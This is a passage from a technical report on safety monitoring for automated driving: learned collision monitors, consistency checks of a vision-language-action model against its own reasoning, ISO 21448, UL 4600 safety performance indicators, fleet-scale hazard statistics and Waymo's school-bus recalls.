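SelfOracle and ThirdEye both detect departures from normal rather than danger. Fresh snow beside an empty, well-gritted road looks unfamiliar but may be harmless. A car that cuts in eight metres ahead on a sunny motorway is a danger, but the image may resemble thousands of earlier ones. SelfOracle's false-alarm rate more than doubled in changed weather because many of the unfamiliar stretches caused the car no trouble.

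Kang and Seo (2026), in *CUSP*, make the same distinction for off-road robots, where unfamiliar ground may be safe and familiar ground may become unsafe. They train their alarm on human judgements of danger. Recordings of field trips contain hardly any failures, because the person supervising the robot takes over first. So for each takeover, three annotators review the video and mark the first moment at which continuing would lead the robot into the hazard. The label is the median of the three times.

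From these labels, a network learns to estimate the risk that such a moment will come within four seconds. The alarm then accumulates this risk over time:

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k).

Here zₜ is the risk score relative to normal driving at that site, and k is 3. A single frame with a score of 6 adds 3 to the total, and an ordinary frame with a score of 0 then subtracts 3. Four frames in a row with a score of 6 raise the total from 0 to 12. The alarm sounds when the total reaches a threshold set from a short drive at the site.

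Kang and Seo tested the alarm on 142 hazards at five new sites, with every method tuned to ten false alarms an hour. It detected 85, while the best of nine other methods detected 26. This is good evidence that labelling danger is worth the effort. However, the evidence comes from a small wheeled robot on rough ground, and the alarm still missed 40% of the hazards.

### Predicting collisions from messages between modules

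Cheng and colleagues applied the idea of learning from danger to a complete driving system, Baidu's open-source Apollo, in the CARLA driving simulator. Apollo processed the simulated sensor data itself, so the test included its perception errors.

Their monitor reads the messages that Apollo's modules send: the objects detected, their predicted paths, the planned path and the control commands. Small neural networks turn each message into a list of numbers, and another network combines the lists from the last five frames, which cover a quarter of a second. The monitor outputs a collision risk between 0 and 1. It has about 25,000 adjustable weights and takes 2.5 milliseconds per check on an ordinary processor.

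The training label is simple. A frame at time τ counts as unsafe if a collision follows within three seconds:

y = 1 if 0 < τ_col − τ ≤ 3 s, and y = 0 otherwise,

where τ_col is the time of the collision. The researchers chose three seconds as the upper end of the range that earlier studies consider useful for preventive action.

The researchers simulated two situations. In the first, six vehicles follow, overtake, cut in and brake around the car on a highway. In the second, the car crosses an intersection while five vehicles turn or cross in front of it. For each situation, a program generated 12 hours of random runs. The researchers used the first six hours for training, a quarter of the rest to set the alarm thresholds, and the remainder for the final test. In the final test, 25 of the 75 highway runs and 99 of the 132 intersection runs ended in a collision.

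Cheng and colleagues compared the new monitor with three others. Time-to-collision divides the gap by the closing speed, RSS checks the safe distances derived earlier, and an autoencoder modelled on SelfOracle reads the same messages as the new monitor. The researchers aimed for a false-positive rate of 5%, at which one safe frame triggers an alarm every second on average at 20 frames a second.

| Monitor | Cut-in: recall | Cut-in: precision | Intersection: recall | Intersection: precision |
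|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-to-collision | 0% | 0% | 35.0% | 51.3% |
| RSS | 0% | 0% | 2.0% | 40.5% |
| Autoencoder | 11.1% | 5.7% | 23.4% | 32.6% |
| Learned monitor | 48.9% | 21.7% | 64.8% | 71.1% |

These figures count single frames, but a supervisor needs only one timely alarm per collision. By that measure, the learned monitor did even better. It raised an alarm before all 25 collisions on the highway, with a median warning time of 4.2 seconds, and before 98 of the 99 at the intersection, with a median of 2.8 seconds. Time-to-collision warned of every collision at the intersection, but only 1.1 seconds ahead.

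The extra time can determine whether the car stops before hitting something. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h towards a stationary obstacle and starts braking at 6 m/s² half a second after a warning. With 2.8 seconds' warning, it stops about 16 metres short, but with 1.1 seconds' warning it hits the obstacle at about 35 km/h.

### How much the comparison shows

The learned monitor detected every highway collision, but it also raised an alarm in 42 of the 50 highway runs that ended without a collision. It raised an alarm in 67 of the 75 runs overall, so its precision by run was 37.3%, compared with 33.3% for an alarm that sounded in every run. At the intersection, it raised alarms in 26 of the 33 harmless runs. A supervisor that braked at each first alarm would have interrupted most of the safe trips in both tests.

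The long warnings on the highway have the same weakness. Half of them came at least 4.2 seconds before the collision, although the label treats any frame more than three seconds before a collision as safe. The monitor may have predicted these collisions early, or it may have raised the same kind of false alarm that it raised in most of the harmless runs. The frame-level results are better evidence that the monitor responds to danger, because they compare how often it reacts in the last three seconds with how often it reacts at other times.

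RSS did worst among the monitors at the intersection, but it isn't designed to predict collisions. A car that follows another at 20 metres on a motorway may break the rule for an hour without a crash, and this test would count every frame of that hour as a false alarm. The monitors did not intervene in Apollo's driving, so the test also left out the response that RSS prescribes.

The monitors didn't have equal false-alarm rates in the final test either. The published precision and recall imply that, at the intersection, the learned monitor flagged 4.8% of safe frames, time-to-collision 6.0%, the autoencoder 8.7% and RSS 0.5%. RSS has identical results at the stricter target of 1%, so the researchers apparently found no threshold that brought its rate close to 5%. RSS was therefore compared with the other monitors at about a tenth of the permitted false-alarm rate.

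A fairer threshold would probably not have helped RSS. One standard measure rates how well a score separates safe from unsafe frames across all thresholds, with 50% for guessing and 100% for perfect separation. At the intersection, RSS scored 50.6%, time-to-collision 85.7% and the learned monitor 91.8%. The learned monitor's lead over time-to-collision there is much smaller on this measure than in the table. On the highway the lead is wider, with the learned monitor at 77.4% and time-to-collision at 55.8%.

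The highway test also includes only 25 collisions. Its 1,242 unsafe frames all come from these, about 50 per collision, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical. A monitor that misses one collision in ten would still have about a 7% chance of catching all 25.

Crashes were also far more common than on real roads, which inflates every precision figure. At the intersection, 15% of the test frames were unsafe. If one frame in 10,000 were unsafe, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of about 0.1%.

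The results give only modest support to the argument that failures arise between modules. Cheng and colleagues also trained a version that read nothing but the perception messages. They compared the versions by F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R in one number:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The perception-only version reached 28.3% on the highway and 62.0% at the intersection, compared with 30.1% and 67.8% for the full monitor. Most of the performance therefore comes from the list of detected objects, so this monitor too has little information to use when perception misses a pedestrian.

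### Searching for the monitor's mistakes

A trained monitor is only as good as the situations in its training data, and six hours of random runs leave gaps. The second part of EvoEye is a search for runs that the current monitor judges badly. For each simulated run x with n checks, the program computes the average error

f(x) = (1/n) Σ |ŷᵢ − yᵢ|,

where ŷᵢ is the predicted risk and yᵢ is the label. If the monitor gives a risk of 0.2 just before a collision, the error for that frame is 0.8.

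The program then picks an earlier run at random and either changes it slightly or draws a fresh run from the whole range of possibilities. It is more likely to make a small change where the errors of similar runs are large or vary a lot, since more mistakes probably lie nearby. After every 20 new runs, the program retrains the monitor and recalculates all the errors. The search therefore moves on from situations the monitor has learned to handle, whereas a search for collisions alone may keep returning to crashes the monitor already predicts.

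Six more hours of simulation raised recall on the test set from 48.9% to 56.4% on the highway and from 64.8% to 75.0% at the intersection. Precision rose slightly on the highway, to 24.8%, and fell slightly at the intersection, to 68.5%.

Of the unsafe frames that the first monitor had missed, the retrained monitor caught 31.2% on the highway and 47.9% at the intersection. Any retrained monitor would catch some of these frames, because the starting figure is zero by definition. Random extra runs are a fairer comparison, and with the same six hours they led to 13.5% and 38.8%. The targeted search therefore had a much larger advantage on the highway, where random runs did not improve the overall F1 score. At the intersection, random runs produced about 40% of the targeted search's F1 gain.

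More data doesn't help every monitor. The autoencoder gained almost nothing from the same search, and its F1 score on the highway fell from 7.5% to 6.6%. It trains only on frames without a collision, so it can't use the crashes the search finds.

### Checking a driving model against its own reasoning

Some newer driving models produce a possible specification themselves. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and generates a short text about what the car should do and why, followed by a trajectory. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, tested whether a monitor can use the text as a rule for the trajectory. If the text specifies a lane change to the left but the trajectory stays in the lane, something has gone wrong. The model generates a new rule at every planning step, without an engineer having to write it.

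Researchers collected 150 pairs of statements and trajectories from Alpamayo 1.5, an open model from Nvidia, in a simulator that reconstructs real drives. A statement can serve as a rule only if it fits the scene, proposes something safe and makes sense. People judged that 100 of the statements met all three conditions. Of the other 50, 43 did not fit the scene, for example because they described a car as "ahead" when it was in the next lane.

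The statements were most reliable for routine driving. Those about keeping the lane passed in 61 of 75 cases, but those about changing lanes passed in only 16 of 42, and those about yielding in 3 of 8. A supervisor would therefore have its least reliable rules for the manoeuvres that most closely involve other vehicles.

For 26 of the 100 reliable statements, people found that the trajectory didn't do what the text described. The simplest monitor, which looked up about 200 phrases in a dictionary and compared them with labels for the car's movement, reached an F1 score of 0.38. The better monitors gave the text and the trajectory to another AI model, which judged whether they matched. With only the trajectory's coordinates and speeds, these scored between 0.56 and 0.62, depending on the judging model. Adding the car's position relative to the lane raised the range to 0.65 to 0.82.

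One case shows why a trajectory should be measured relative to the lane. The statement called for a nudge to the left around a rubbish bin, but the trajectory ended 6.6 metres to the right of the car's original heading because the road curved right. Relative to the centre of the lane, the car moved from about one metre right to half a metre left, which matches the statement.

The best monitor found 21 of the 26 mismatches and raised four false alarms. But not every mismatch is dangerous, and a trajectory can be unsafe even when it matches its stated reasoning. Nine of the 100 trajectories were unsafe, and two of those matched. In a second set of 15 unsafe trajectories from hazardous scenes, five matched. Even a perfect consistency check would have missed these seven.

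The best monitor flagged seven of the nine unsafe trajectories and 18 of the 91 safe ones. A version of SelfOracle adapted to the simulator flagged three of the nine unsafe trajectories and 16 safe ones. Yu and colleagues treat it as a simple reference point and expect that stronger monitors could do better.

The result also depends on people first removing the unreliable statements. Those 50 statements came with another eight of the collection's 17 unsafe trajectories. On the road, a program would have to decide which statements to trust, a problem the researchers leave to future work.

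Speed is another obstacle. The driving model makes a new plan every tenth of a second, but the judging models that generate text typically took 4 to 30 seconds when given the lane information. A model that returns only probabilities took about a tenth of a second, but it had the lowest F1 score in that group, 0.65. The researchers didn't time the most accurate judge.

### Specifications hidden in labels

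Critics can object that a learned monitor still has a specification, which has moved into the labels and the training data. In EvoEye, near misses and running a red light without a crash both count as safe. An alarm 2.9 seconds before a collision counts as correct, but one 3.1 seconds before counts as a mistake. SelfOracle's definition of normal driving comes from sunny laps at up to 30 miles per hour. For the off-road robot, annotators judge where danger begins, and they watch the video knowing that somebody took over.

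These choices are harder to examine than a written rule. If a rule comes from a hazard analysis, an assessor can look up the hazard that explains it. To explain an alarm from EvoEye's monitor, the assessor would have to examine 25,000 weights, and nobody can prove from those weights that the monitor will react to the next cut-in.

The training label "a collision within three seconds" is short, and anyone can read it and disagree with it. Because it describes an outcome, it covers every cause of collision in the data, including causes nobody has identified. An analyst who uses STPA to derive monitors for the causes of an unsafe action has to think of each cause first.

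Engineers can also use the search to extend the specification. A program can find situations that the monitor misjudges, simulate more of them and retrain the monitor overnight, without anyone having to explain what the new cases have in common. The improvement over random runs shows that this works to some degree.

EvoEye's search varies only the parameters its designers chose. On the highway, 20 parameters set the vehicles' positions, speeds, cut-ins and braking, and at the intersection, 10 parameters set speeds and starting times. The search can find an awkward cut-in that no engineer would have imagined, but not a flooded lane or a police officer's signal, which no parameter represents. It also can't correct the label. If three seconds is too little time for a heavy lorry to stop on a wet road, the search will still only make the monitor more accurate at predicting collisions three seconds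 ahead.

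## Treating the rules as permanently incomplete

Some engineers and standards committees expect every set of rules to miss some cases, like the flooded lane. For safety, they rely on limiting where and how much the cars drive, and on correcting the rules while the cars are in service.

Their best argument is that testing can miss most hazards when each one is rare. Suppose there are 1,000 hazards, each occurring once in 10 million kilometres, so that a car meets one every 10,000 kilometres on average. A test drive of a million kilometres would reveal about 95 of them. If engineers fixed all 95 perfectly, the car would still meet a hazard about every 11,000 kilometres. With ten times as much testing, it would still meet one about every 27,000 kilometres. If a single common hazard had caused all the encounters, the first test would almost certainly have revealed it, and engineers could have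 eliminated them all with one fix.

The list of hazards also keeps changing. Electric scooters appear on the streets, councils redesign junctions, and a software update can change which images a detector gets wrong.

### Known and unknown scenarios

The international standard ISO 21448, published in 2022, builds this expectation into the development process. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which means the absence of unreasonable risk from a function that has no fault but is inadequate. The function may be inadequate because its performance is limited or because its specification requires the wrong behavior, such as too little braking.

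Under the standard, engineers sort driving scenarios into four groups by whether they know about the scenario and whether the car behaves hazardously in it. They aim to shrink the two hazardous groups. A pedestrian against a low sun starts as an unknown hazardous scenario. Once a test reveals the problem, the scenario becomes known, and engineers can improve the detector or keep the car off the road when the sun is low.

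*STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) describes the standard's steps. Engineers specify the system, identify hazards and set criteria for acceptable risk. They then look for triggering conditions, the circumstances that turn a limitation into hazardous behaviour. They test the known hazardous scenarios, explore for unknown ones, and change the design if the risk is too high. They keep searching after the cars go on sale and feed new findings back into the process. The standard therefore allows engineers to release a car while some hazardous scenarios remain unknown, provided they judge the remaining risk reasonable.

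Engineers can estimate how often unseen scenarios will occur, even though they cannot count them. They can borrow a method from statisticians who study rare species, who divide the number of species seen exactly once by the total number of observations. In the example above, about 90 hazards would appear exactly once in the first million kilometres, which gives an estimate of one unseen hazard per 11,000 kilometres and matches the true figure. The method works only if engineers recognise a hazard when the car meets it and future roads resemble the test roads.

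### Why a failure rate is not enough

ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in vehicle electronics, covers hazards that arise when a system deviates from its specified behaviour. Engineers rate each hazard by its severity, how well people could control it, and exposure, which is how often the car is in a situation where the failure would matter. A cracked solder joint can break on an empty road as easily as at a crossing, so it makes sense to treat exposure separately from the fault. But when a failure comes from a performance limitation, the situation helps cause it.

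The general formula is

P(failure and dangerous situation) = P(failure | dangerous situation) × P(dangerous situation),

where the bar means "given". If faults are independent of the situation, the first factor on the right is simply the overall failure rate. Suppose a fault disables the brakes 0.01% of the time and the car needs them 1% of the time. The two then coincide at one moment in a million.

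Now suppose a detector misses obstacles for the same 0.01% of the time. It can miss an obstacle only when there is one, so every miss happens when the car needs to brake. Failure and danger then coincide at one moment in 10,000, a hundred times as often as before. A low overall failure rate is therefore weak evidence of safety unless engineers also know when the failures happen. A self-test on an empty road gives little information about how the detector will perform at the next crossing.

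### How many missed frames cause a crash

A detector that misses a parked car in one camera frame will probably do no harm, because it may find the car in the next. Czarnecki and Kuwajima argue that ISO 21448 lacks the concepts to separate harmless errors from hazardous ones. Their error model, STEAM, describes errors as sequences in time. Their method, MoSAFE, starts from hazardous behaviour of the whole vehicle and works backwards through its modules to the error patterns that could cause that behaviour.

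In their example, a car travelling at 15 m/s has to stop behind a stationary vehicle 117.5 metres ahead. It plans to brake gently, at 1 m/s², and stop 5 metres short. If perception loses the vehicle, the car stops braking and may accelerate at 1 m/s². When the vehicle reappears, the car can brake at up to 8 m/s².

The shortest interruption that can cause contact lasts 1.97 seconds, and it does so only late in the approach, when the car has slowed to about 2.5 m/s. At the start of the approach, the car would still have 88 metres to stop after the same interruption and would need only 14. Interruptions totalling more than 3.57 seconds can cause an impact above 10.3 m/s (37 km/h), which falls in the highest severity class.

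Czarnecki and Kuwajima then work back to a limit on the detector's misses. The planned stop takes 15 seconds, or 150 frames at ten frames per second. A tracker between the detector and the planner keeps track of an object through a few missed frames. It can fill in misses but never adds any, so fewer than 19 misses in the 150 frames can't cause a collision. The limit is cautious, because 19 or more misses may be harmless if they are spread out.

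Engineers cannot tell from an average miss rate whether the misses are spread evenly or concentrated on certain vehicles. Suppose the detector misses 5% of frames. If the misses are independent, 19 or more will occur in about one approach in 5,000. But if one approach in twenty is to an unusual trailer that the detector never finds, and it finds every other vehicle in every frame, the average is still 5% and the car will hit one vehicle in twenty.

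The researchers tested the method on a complete driving system in a detailed simulator. With that system's settings, the model predicted that up to 16 consecutive missed frames would be safe. They injected between 23 and 27 misses at the moment the model identified as the most dangerous, and repeated each test 100 times. The car never crashed with 23 misses, crashed in 17% of runs with 24, and crashed in every run with 27. The predicted limit was conservative mainly because the model assumed full acceleration during each interruption.

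The result supports the model's limit of 16, but it gives weaker support to the limit of 23 that the researchers draw from the simulation. The crash rate could still be as high as 3% even with no crashes in 100 runs, and fewer misses might be enough to cause a crash if the model chose the wrong moment.

ISO 21448 calls for engineers to identify triggering conditions, but Czarnecki and Kuwajima doubt that this is always feasible or necessary for AI components. A network may miss a vehicle because of something in the background that nobody can describe. They propose grouping driving conditions by factors such as vehicle type and weather, and measuring the rate of hazardous error patterns in each group. Engineers can then bound the risk without knowing what triggers the errors. The bound holds only if the test data represent real driving conditions. If the data omit a rare type of trailer, the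 measured rate will not include the errors it causes.

### Narrowing the domain and checking its limits

If the rate in some category is too high, engineers can improve the detector, widen the safety margins or remove the category from the ODD. Removing it is usually quickest, and also reduces the number of unknown hazards a car can meet. For example, a shuttle can avoid level crossings by keeping to five kilometres of mapped streets that have none.

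The supervisor then must check during the drive that the vehicle is still inside its ODD. It compares the position with a map of permitted roads, and the speed, light, rain and visibility with their limits. If the vehicle is about to leave the ODD, the supervisor prompts the human user, if there is one, to take over, or brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition.

This check has to account for how conditions may change before the car can stop safely. Suppose the ODD requires visibility of at least 150 metres and the car needs 20 seconds to reach the hard shoulder. If fog can reduce visibility by 5 metres a second, the car may lose 100 metres of visibility on the way, so the supervisor has to act at 250 metres. On many mornings visibility would fall to 200 metres and then recover, and the car would have stopped unnecessarily.

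An obvious objection is that ODD limits are rules too and, as with flooded roads, the supervisor has to recognise each condition they exclude.

Some limits, though, are much easier to detect than the failures they cause. To avoid glare, the supervisor can calculate the sun's position from the date, time and location, compare it with the car's heading, and choose another route when the car would face a low sun. It doesn't have to find the pedestrian or even measure the glare. But the car also avoids those roads on cloudy days.

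Floods are harder to handle. An operator could suspend its service wherever forecasters have issued a flood warning, but a burst water main can flood a street without one. The objection therefore holds for conditions that arise locally and without warning.

### From an assumption to an alarm

A safety case rests on assumptions that engineers can keep testing after release. For example, if the RSS distance assumes that the car ahead brakes at no more than 8 m/s², the fleet can record each time a car ahead brakes harder. Engineers will then learn that the assumption is wrong without waiting for a collision.

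UL 4600, first published in 2020 as a safety standard for autonomous products, calls such a measurement a safety performance indicator. It consists of a measured quantity and a threshold, tied to a particular claim in the safety case. For example, "hard braking events per month" becomes a safety performance indicator only when someone states which claim would be false if the number rose above a certain level.

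This example continues the braking case above, with invented numbers. The safety case includes the claim that the detector rarely loses a stationary vehicle, and the assumption that it misses ten or more frames in at most one approach in 10,000. Since a crash takes at least 19 missed frames, ten missed frames are an early warning.

To measure this, the software checks its recording after each approach. By then it has detected the vehicle at close range, so it can count the earlier frames in which the vehicle should have been visible but was missing. This check can't catch a vehicle that the car never detects, and engineers would need another sensor or a collision report to find out about it.

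The fleet makes 50,000 approaches a week, so the assumption allows an average of five events. Chance alone will produce more in some weeks. If the engineers set the alarm to sound at 12 events in a week, a fleet that exactly meets the assumption will trigger it about once every three and a half years. If the true rate has tripled, the alarm has an 82% chance of sounding in the first week. If the rate has doubled, the chance is 30% each week, and detection will take about three weeks on average.

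The team decides on the response before release. At 12 events, it lowers the speed limit for the whole fleet and reviews the recordings. If most of the events involve, say, low trailers at dusk, it removes dusk from the operational design domain (ODD), retrains the detector and restores the old limits once the rate has fallen. Without an agreed response, the operator might spend weeks debating whether the rise was real while the cars kept driving.

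### Agreeing on what to measure

The look-back measurement works only if the tracker stores the missing frames and makes them available to the monitor. Engineers have to decide early whether it will, because the choice affects the messages between modules, the memory and sometimes the sensors. Schubert, Loba and colleagues (2026) propose a process for these decisions in *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements*. They developed it in autotech.agil, a German research project with four prototype vehicles, where people were often unsure what information their colleagues needed.

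The process divides the work among four roles. Safety engineers derive indicators from the safety requirements. Function experts add indicators based on how each component works and fails, and determine what the software can measure. System engineers fit the resulting interfaces into the architecture, and a coordinator records the reason for each indicator so that reviewers can trace it. The groups revisit their choices in several rounds.

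Their example is a pedestrian on a crossing. The safety engineers want to monitor the probability that the car misses the pedestrian, but no component can measure this during the drive. The function experts therefore suggest substitutes. One is to run several networks and see how much their outputs differ. Another is to switch off random parts of one network and see how much its output changes. They would also record the time of day, the weather and the vehicle's speed, which affect how well perception works.

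The substitution is a weak point, since several networks trained on the same images may all classify an occupied crossing as empty with high confidence. Engineers would need to show, on recordings where they know where the pedestrians are, that the substitute rises when the detector misses more of them. Schubert and colleagues base the process on their experience in one project and don't measure whether it leads to better indicators. They assume that companies such as Zoox and Waymo follow a defined process for choosing indicators, but they know of no public one.

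### Standards and regulation in October 2026

Two recent ISO documents give guidance on these tasks, though neither is a law. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, concerns AI in road vehicles. According to Czarnecki and Kuwajima, it covers safety requirements for AI components, the quality and completeness of data, and measures to control failures. ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, covers the design, testing and post-deployment safety of Level 3 and Level 4 systems. It exempts systems that were already in operation or under development when it was published, according to the scope in BSI's *Road vehicles safety for automated driving systems*.

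The UN's rules will have legal force, but the vote in June 2026 did not bring them into effect everywhere. They exist in two versions, each under a different treaty. On 30 July, the United Nations notified member countries about the version that leads to type approval (United Nations, 2026). That version counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so its status will remain open until the end of January 2027. The other version is a global technical regulation. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each signatory is expected to start bringing all or part of it into national law, but can give written notice if it decides that it can't.

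Both versions come close to the view that rules need continual correction. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group explained that the versions rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests. The January draft, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), requires the system to drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" and requires manufacturers to record safety data and report critical and significant occurrences.

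When a vehicle leaves its ODD, it should reach what the UN texts call a mitigated risk condition. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal from April, would clarify in the official guidance that the vehicle must aim to stop in a safe, legal place, whether or not the system relies on a human fallback. But in *ADS* (2026), from the same day, SAE reads the regulation as not requiring a report when the vehicle completes its stop in an unsafe place. On that reading, a car that stopped in the middle lane of a motorway at night could have met the condition, and the regulator might never hear of it. Manufacturers would then be correcting their rules while official reports could omit some of the most useful cases.

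GlobalAutoRegs reports that the drafting group also has a list of unfinished work, including a common way to describe ODDs and improved requirements for safety cases and in-service monitoring.

China has set firmer dates. Its mandatory standard GB 44721:2026, which GlobalAutoRegs lists as published on 30 July 2026, will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028. The standard requires a vehicle with a Level 3 system to carry out a manoeuvre to reach a minimal risk condition if the user fails to take over.

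### Learning on public roads

If engineers correct the rules while the vehicles are in service, other road users are exposed to hazards the engineers have not yet discovered. Pedestrians have not agreed to this risk, and monitoring may identify a hazard only after it has injured someone.

Supporters of this view can answer that the unknown hazards exist whether or not anybody monitors them. They can also reduce the harm done in learning each lesson. An indicator such as missed frames gives warning before a crash, a trained driver can sit in the first cars, and a new rule can run with its decisions recorded but not carried out before it controls a vehicle.

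Limiting the size of the fleet also helps. Suppose an unidentified hazard occurs once per million kilometres, and engineers need a week after the first event to understand it and restrict the ODD. Ten cars that each drive 200 kilometres a day will encounter it about once in 500 days, and almost certainly not again before the restriction. A fleet of 10,000 such cars will encounter it twice a day, or about 15 times before the restriction.

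The small fleet is safer, but its operator learns about hazards slowly. After a year, there is a 48% chance that the fleet has not met the hazard at all. If so, an operator who then expands to 10,000 cars does so with the hazard unfixed. A long, uneventful trial is therefore poor evidence that a large fleet is ready. The operator can still limit the harm by responding faster. If it withdraws the 10,000 cars from the affected conditions within a day, they will meet the hazard about three times instead of 15, even if the permanent fix takes months.

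## Whether hazardous situations can be listed in advance

A larger fleet encounters an unlisted hazard sooner, but engineers disagree about whether every list must leave some hazards out. Engineers who derive their rules from hazard analysis need a list that covers every danger warranting a rule. Critics say no such list can exist for public roads, and they often begin their argument by counting the possible situations.

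### Counting the variants

EvoEye's highway test described each simulated run with 20 parameters, such as the speeds and starting positions of the other vehicles. If each parameter can take ten values, this one scenario has 10²⁰ variants. Running them all at a billion simulations a second would take about 3,200 years. Detailed simulators are much slower. If each run takes ten seconds, 10,000 computers would need about three billion years.

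Abstraction, which means treating similar values as one class, greatly reduces the number. With two classes for each parameter, the same 10,000 computers would finish in 17 minutes. With three classes they would need 40 days, and with four, 35 years.

Testing one value from a class works well when that value is the worst for every purpose. Harder braking by the car ahead always leaves less room, so a check at the hardest assumed braking also covers every gentler case. RSS uses this to cover infinitely many situations with one formula. Camera images can't be ranked from easiest to hardest in this way. In the class "sun below 10 degrees", glare may hide a pedestrian at only one angle, and a test at any other angle would miss the problem.

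Engineers can also keep all ten values of each parameter but test only pairs of values. Each run covers 190 pairs, and about 200 well-chosen runs can cover all 19,000 pairs. That is enough for any hazard that depends on two conditions. But any three parameters have 1,000 combinations of values, and 200 runs can include at most a fifth of them. If a detector fails only for a white trailer seen from the side at dusk, the tests will probably miss the failure.

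A search can do better than a fixed set of runs when danger grows gradually. If a small change in the timing of a cut-in shrinks the smallest gap from eight metres to five, the search program can keep changing the timing in the same direction until the cars collide. A failure that appears suddenly gives the program no trend to follow. If one variant in a billion triggers the failure, a random search at 1,000 runs a second will take about 12 days on average to find it, or about 32 years if only one in a trillion does.

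The count is still weak evidence against a complete list, because a single entry such as "the car ahead brakes hard" covers an enormous number of the 10²⁰ variants. The count shows that engineers can't prove their list complete by testing every variant, but the list might still be complete.

### Rare hazards that add up

Philip Koopman, who researches autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, makes a stronger argument, based on how often hazards occur. A great many kinds of hazard may each be rare but together form a heavy tail, like the 1,000 hazards in the earlier test-drive example. If there are 10,000 kinds and a car meets each one once every 100 million miles on average, it will meet one of them every 10,000 miles on average.

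Suppose also that engineers fix each kind perfectly as soon as any car in the fleet has met it.

| Miles driven by the fleet | Kinds fixed | Kinds left | Miles between encounters with those left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 952 | 9,048 | 11,000 |
| 100 million | 6,321 | 3,679 | 27,000 |
| 300 million | 9,502 | 498 | 200,000 |
| 500 million | 9,933 | 67 | 1.5 million |

On these figures a large fleet would get close to a complete list in the end, but only if no new hazards appeared. Let N be the number of kinds left, T the average distance between encounters with any one kind, and r the number of new kinds that appear per mile. For each mile driven, N changes by

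r − N/T,

so it settles where N/T = r. Since N/T is also the rate at which the fleet meets unfixed hazards, the fleet ends up meeting them exactly as fast as new ones appear.

If 1,000 new kinds of hazardous situation appear each year and the fleet drives 50 million miles a year, it will meet one every 50,000 miles on average. A fleet ten times as large will meet one every 500,000 miles, which makes each mile safer, but it will still meet 1,000 a year.

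The argument depends on how heavy the real tail is, which we can't learn from invented numbers. It is also about encounters rather than injuries. If one encounter in 1,000 injures someone, the original 10,000 kinds together cause one injury every 10 million miles.

### What an uneventful record proves

An operator whose cars have never met a certain hazard can calculate how common it might still be. If the hazard occurs at a rate of λ per mile, the chance of driving n miles without meeting it is e^(−λn). Setting this chance to 5% gives λn = 3.0, so with 95% confidence the true rate is at most

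λ = 3/n.

By what statisticians call the rule of three, a fleet has to drive 300 million miles without an event to show with 95% confidence that it occurs less than once in 100 million miles. If the event happens once, the fleet has to drive about 474 million miles in total. By the same rule, the 30-billion-mile test drive that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculated would have to be three times as long to give 95% confidence.

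The bound can look more reassuring than it is. After 10 million miles without a flooded road, flooded roads could still occur as often as once every 3.3 million miles. A fleet of 4,000 cars that each drive 100 miles a day covers 3.3 million miles in about eight days.

The rule also assumes that encounters are independent and that the roads and software stay the same. Ten million dry miles in Arizona provide little information about driving in Texas in the spring, and a software update can introduce a hazard that was absent from all the earlier miles.

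### A school bus and two rules

The clearest example of such a change comes from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, which files its recalls with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. A software recall can be an over-the-air update or a limit on where the cars drive. Waymo's filings describe the driving system as a whole and don't mention a separate supervisor, so they are evidence of which rules a supervisor would need, but not of how well one worked.

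In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo reports that cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus sometimes drove on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The software had a feature to keep cars out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. The feature had caused no known problems of this kind until a release on 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car as being in the way of the stopped bus or another priority vehicle, and the car moved off.

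The school bus rule therefore existed and triggered, but another rule overrode it. Each rule makes sense by itself, and the update changed neither. Thirty rules have 435 pairs that could conflict, and a thirty-first adds 30 more. Engineers could have looked for this conflict with a joint model like SMOF's, but would have found it only if the model included the case where the car's software judges that it is blocking a stationary bus.

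Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. By 17 November the company had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles, after 12 traffic citations and no collisions. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents reported to it had happened after the update. This doesn't show that the update had no effect, since the faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the fix, while the later period could cover almost a year. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* lists 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, along with Waymo's statement that it had received no citations since March 2026.

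At least one of the later cases had a different cause. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by US transport accident investigators, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus on 12 January. The car then sent a remote agent a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The rule had triggered again, but this time a person overrode it. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

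A hazard analysis of the software alone would not include the remote agent's mistake. Engineers who use STPA could include it, because they can model the agent as another controller whose instructions may be wrong.

### When a whole fleet stops

Some hazards exist only when many vehicles meet the same condition at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo taxis stalled at traffic lights that had gone dark. HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* reports that the taxis blocked streets and held up one emergency vehicle for 40 minutes. Waymo suspended its service, and staff had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand.

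Stopping at a dark traffic signal is a cautious response for one car, and an analyst who considered only that car might rate the hazard as minor. HeadTopics gives no technical cause for the stalls, but whatever the cause, no effective rule got those 63 cars out of the way. The fleet needed a rule for what cars should do when many of them stop in the same district.

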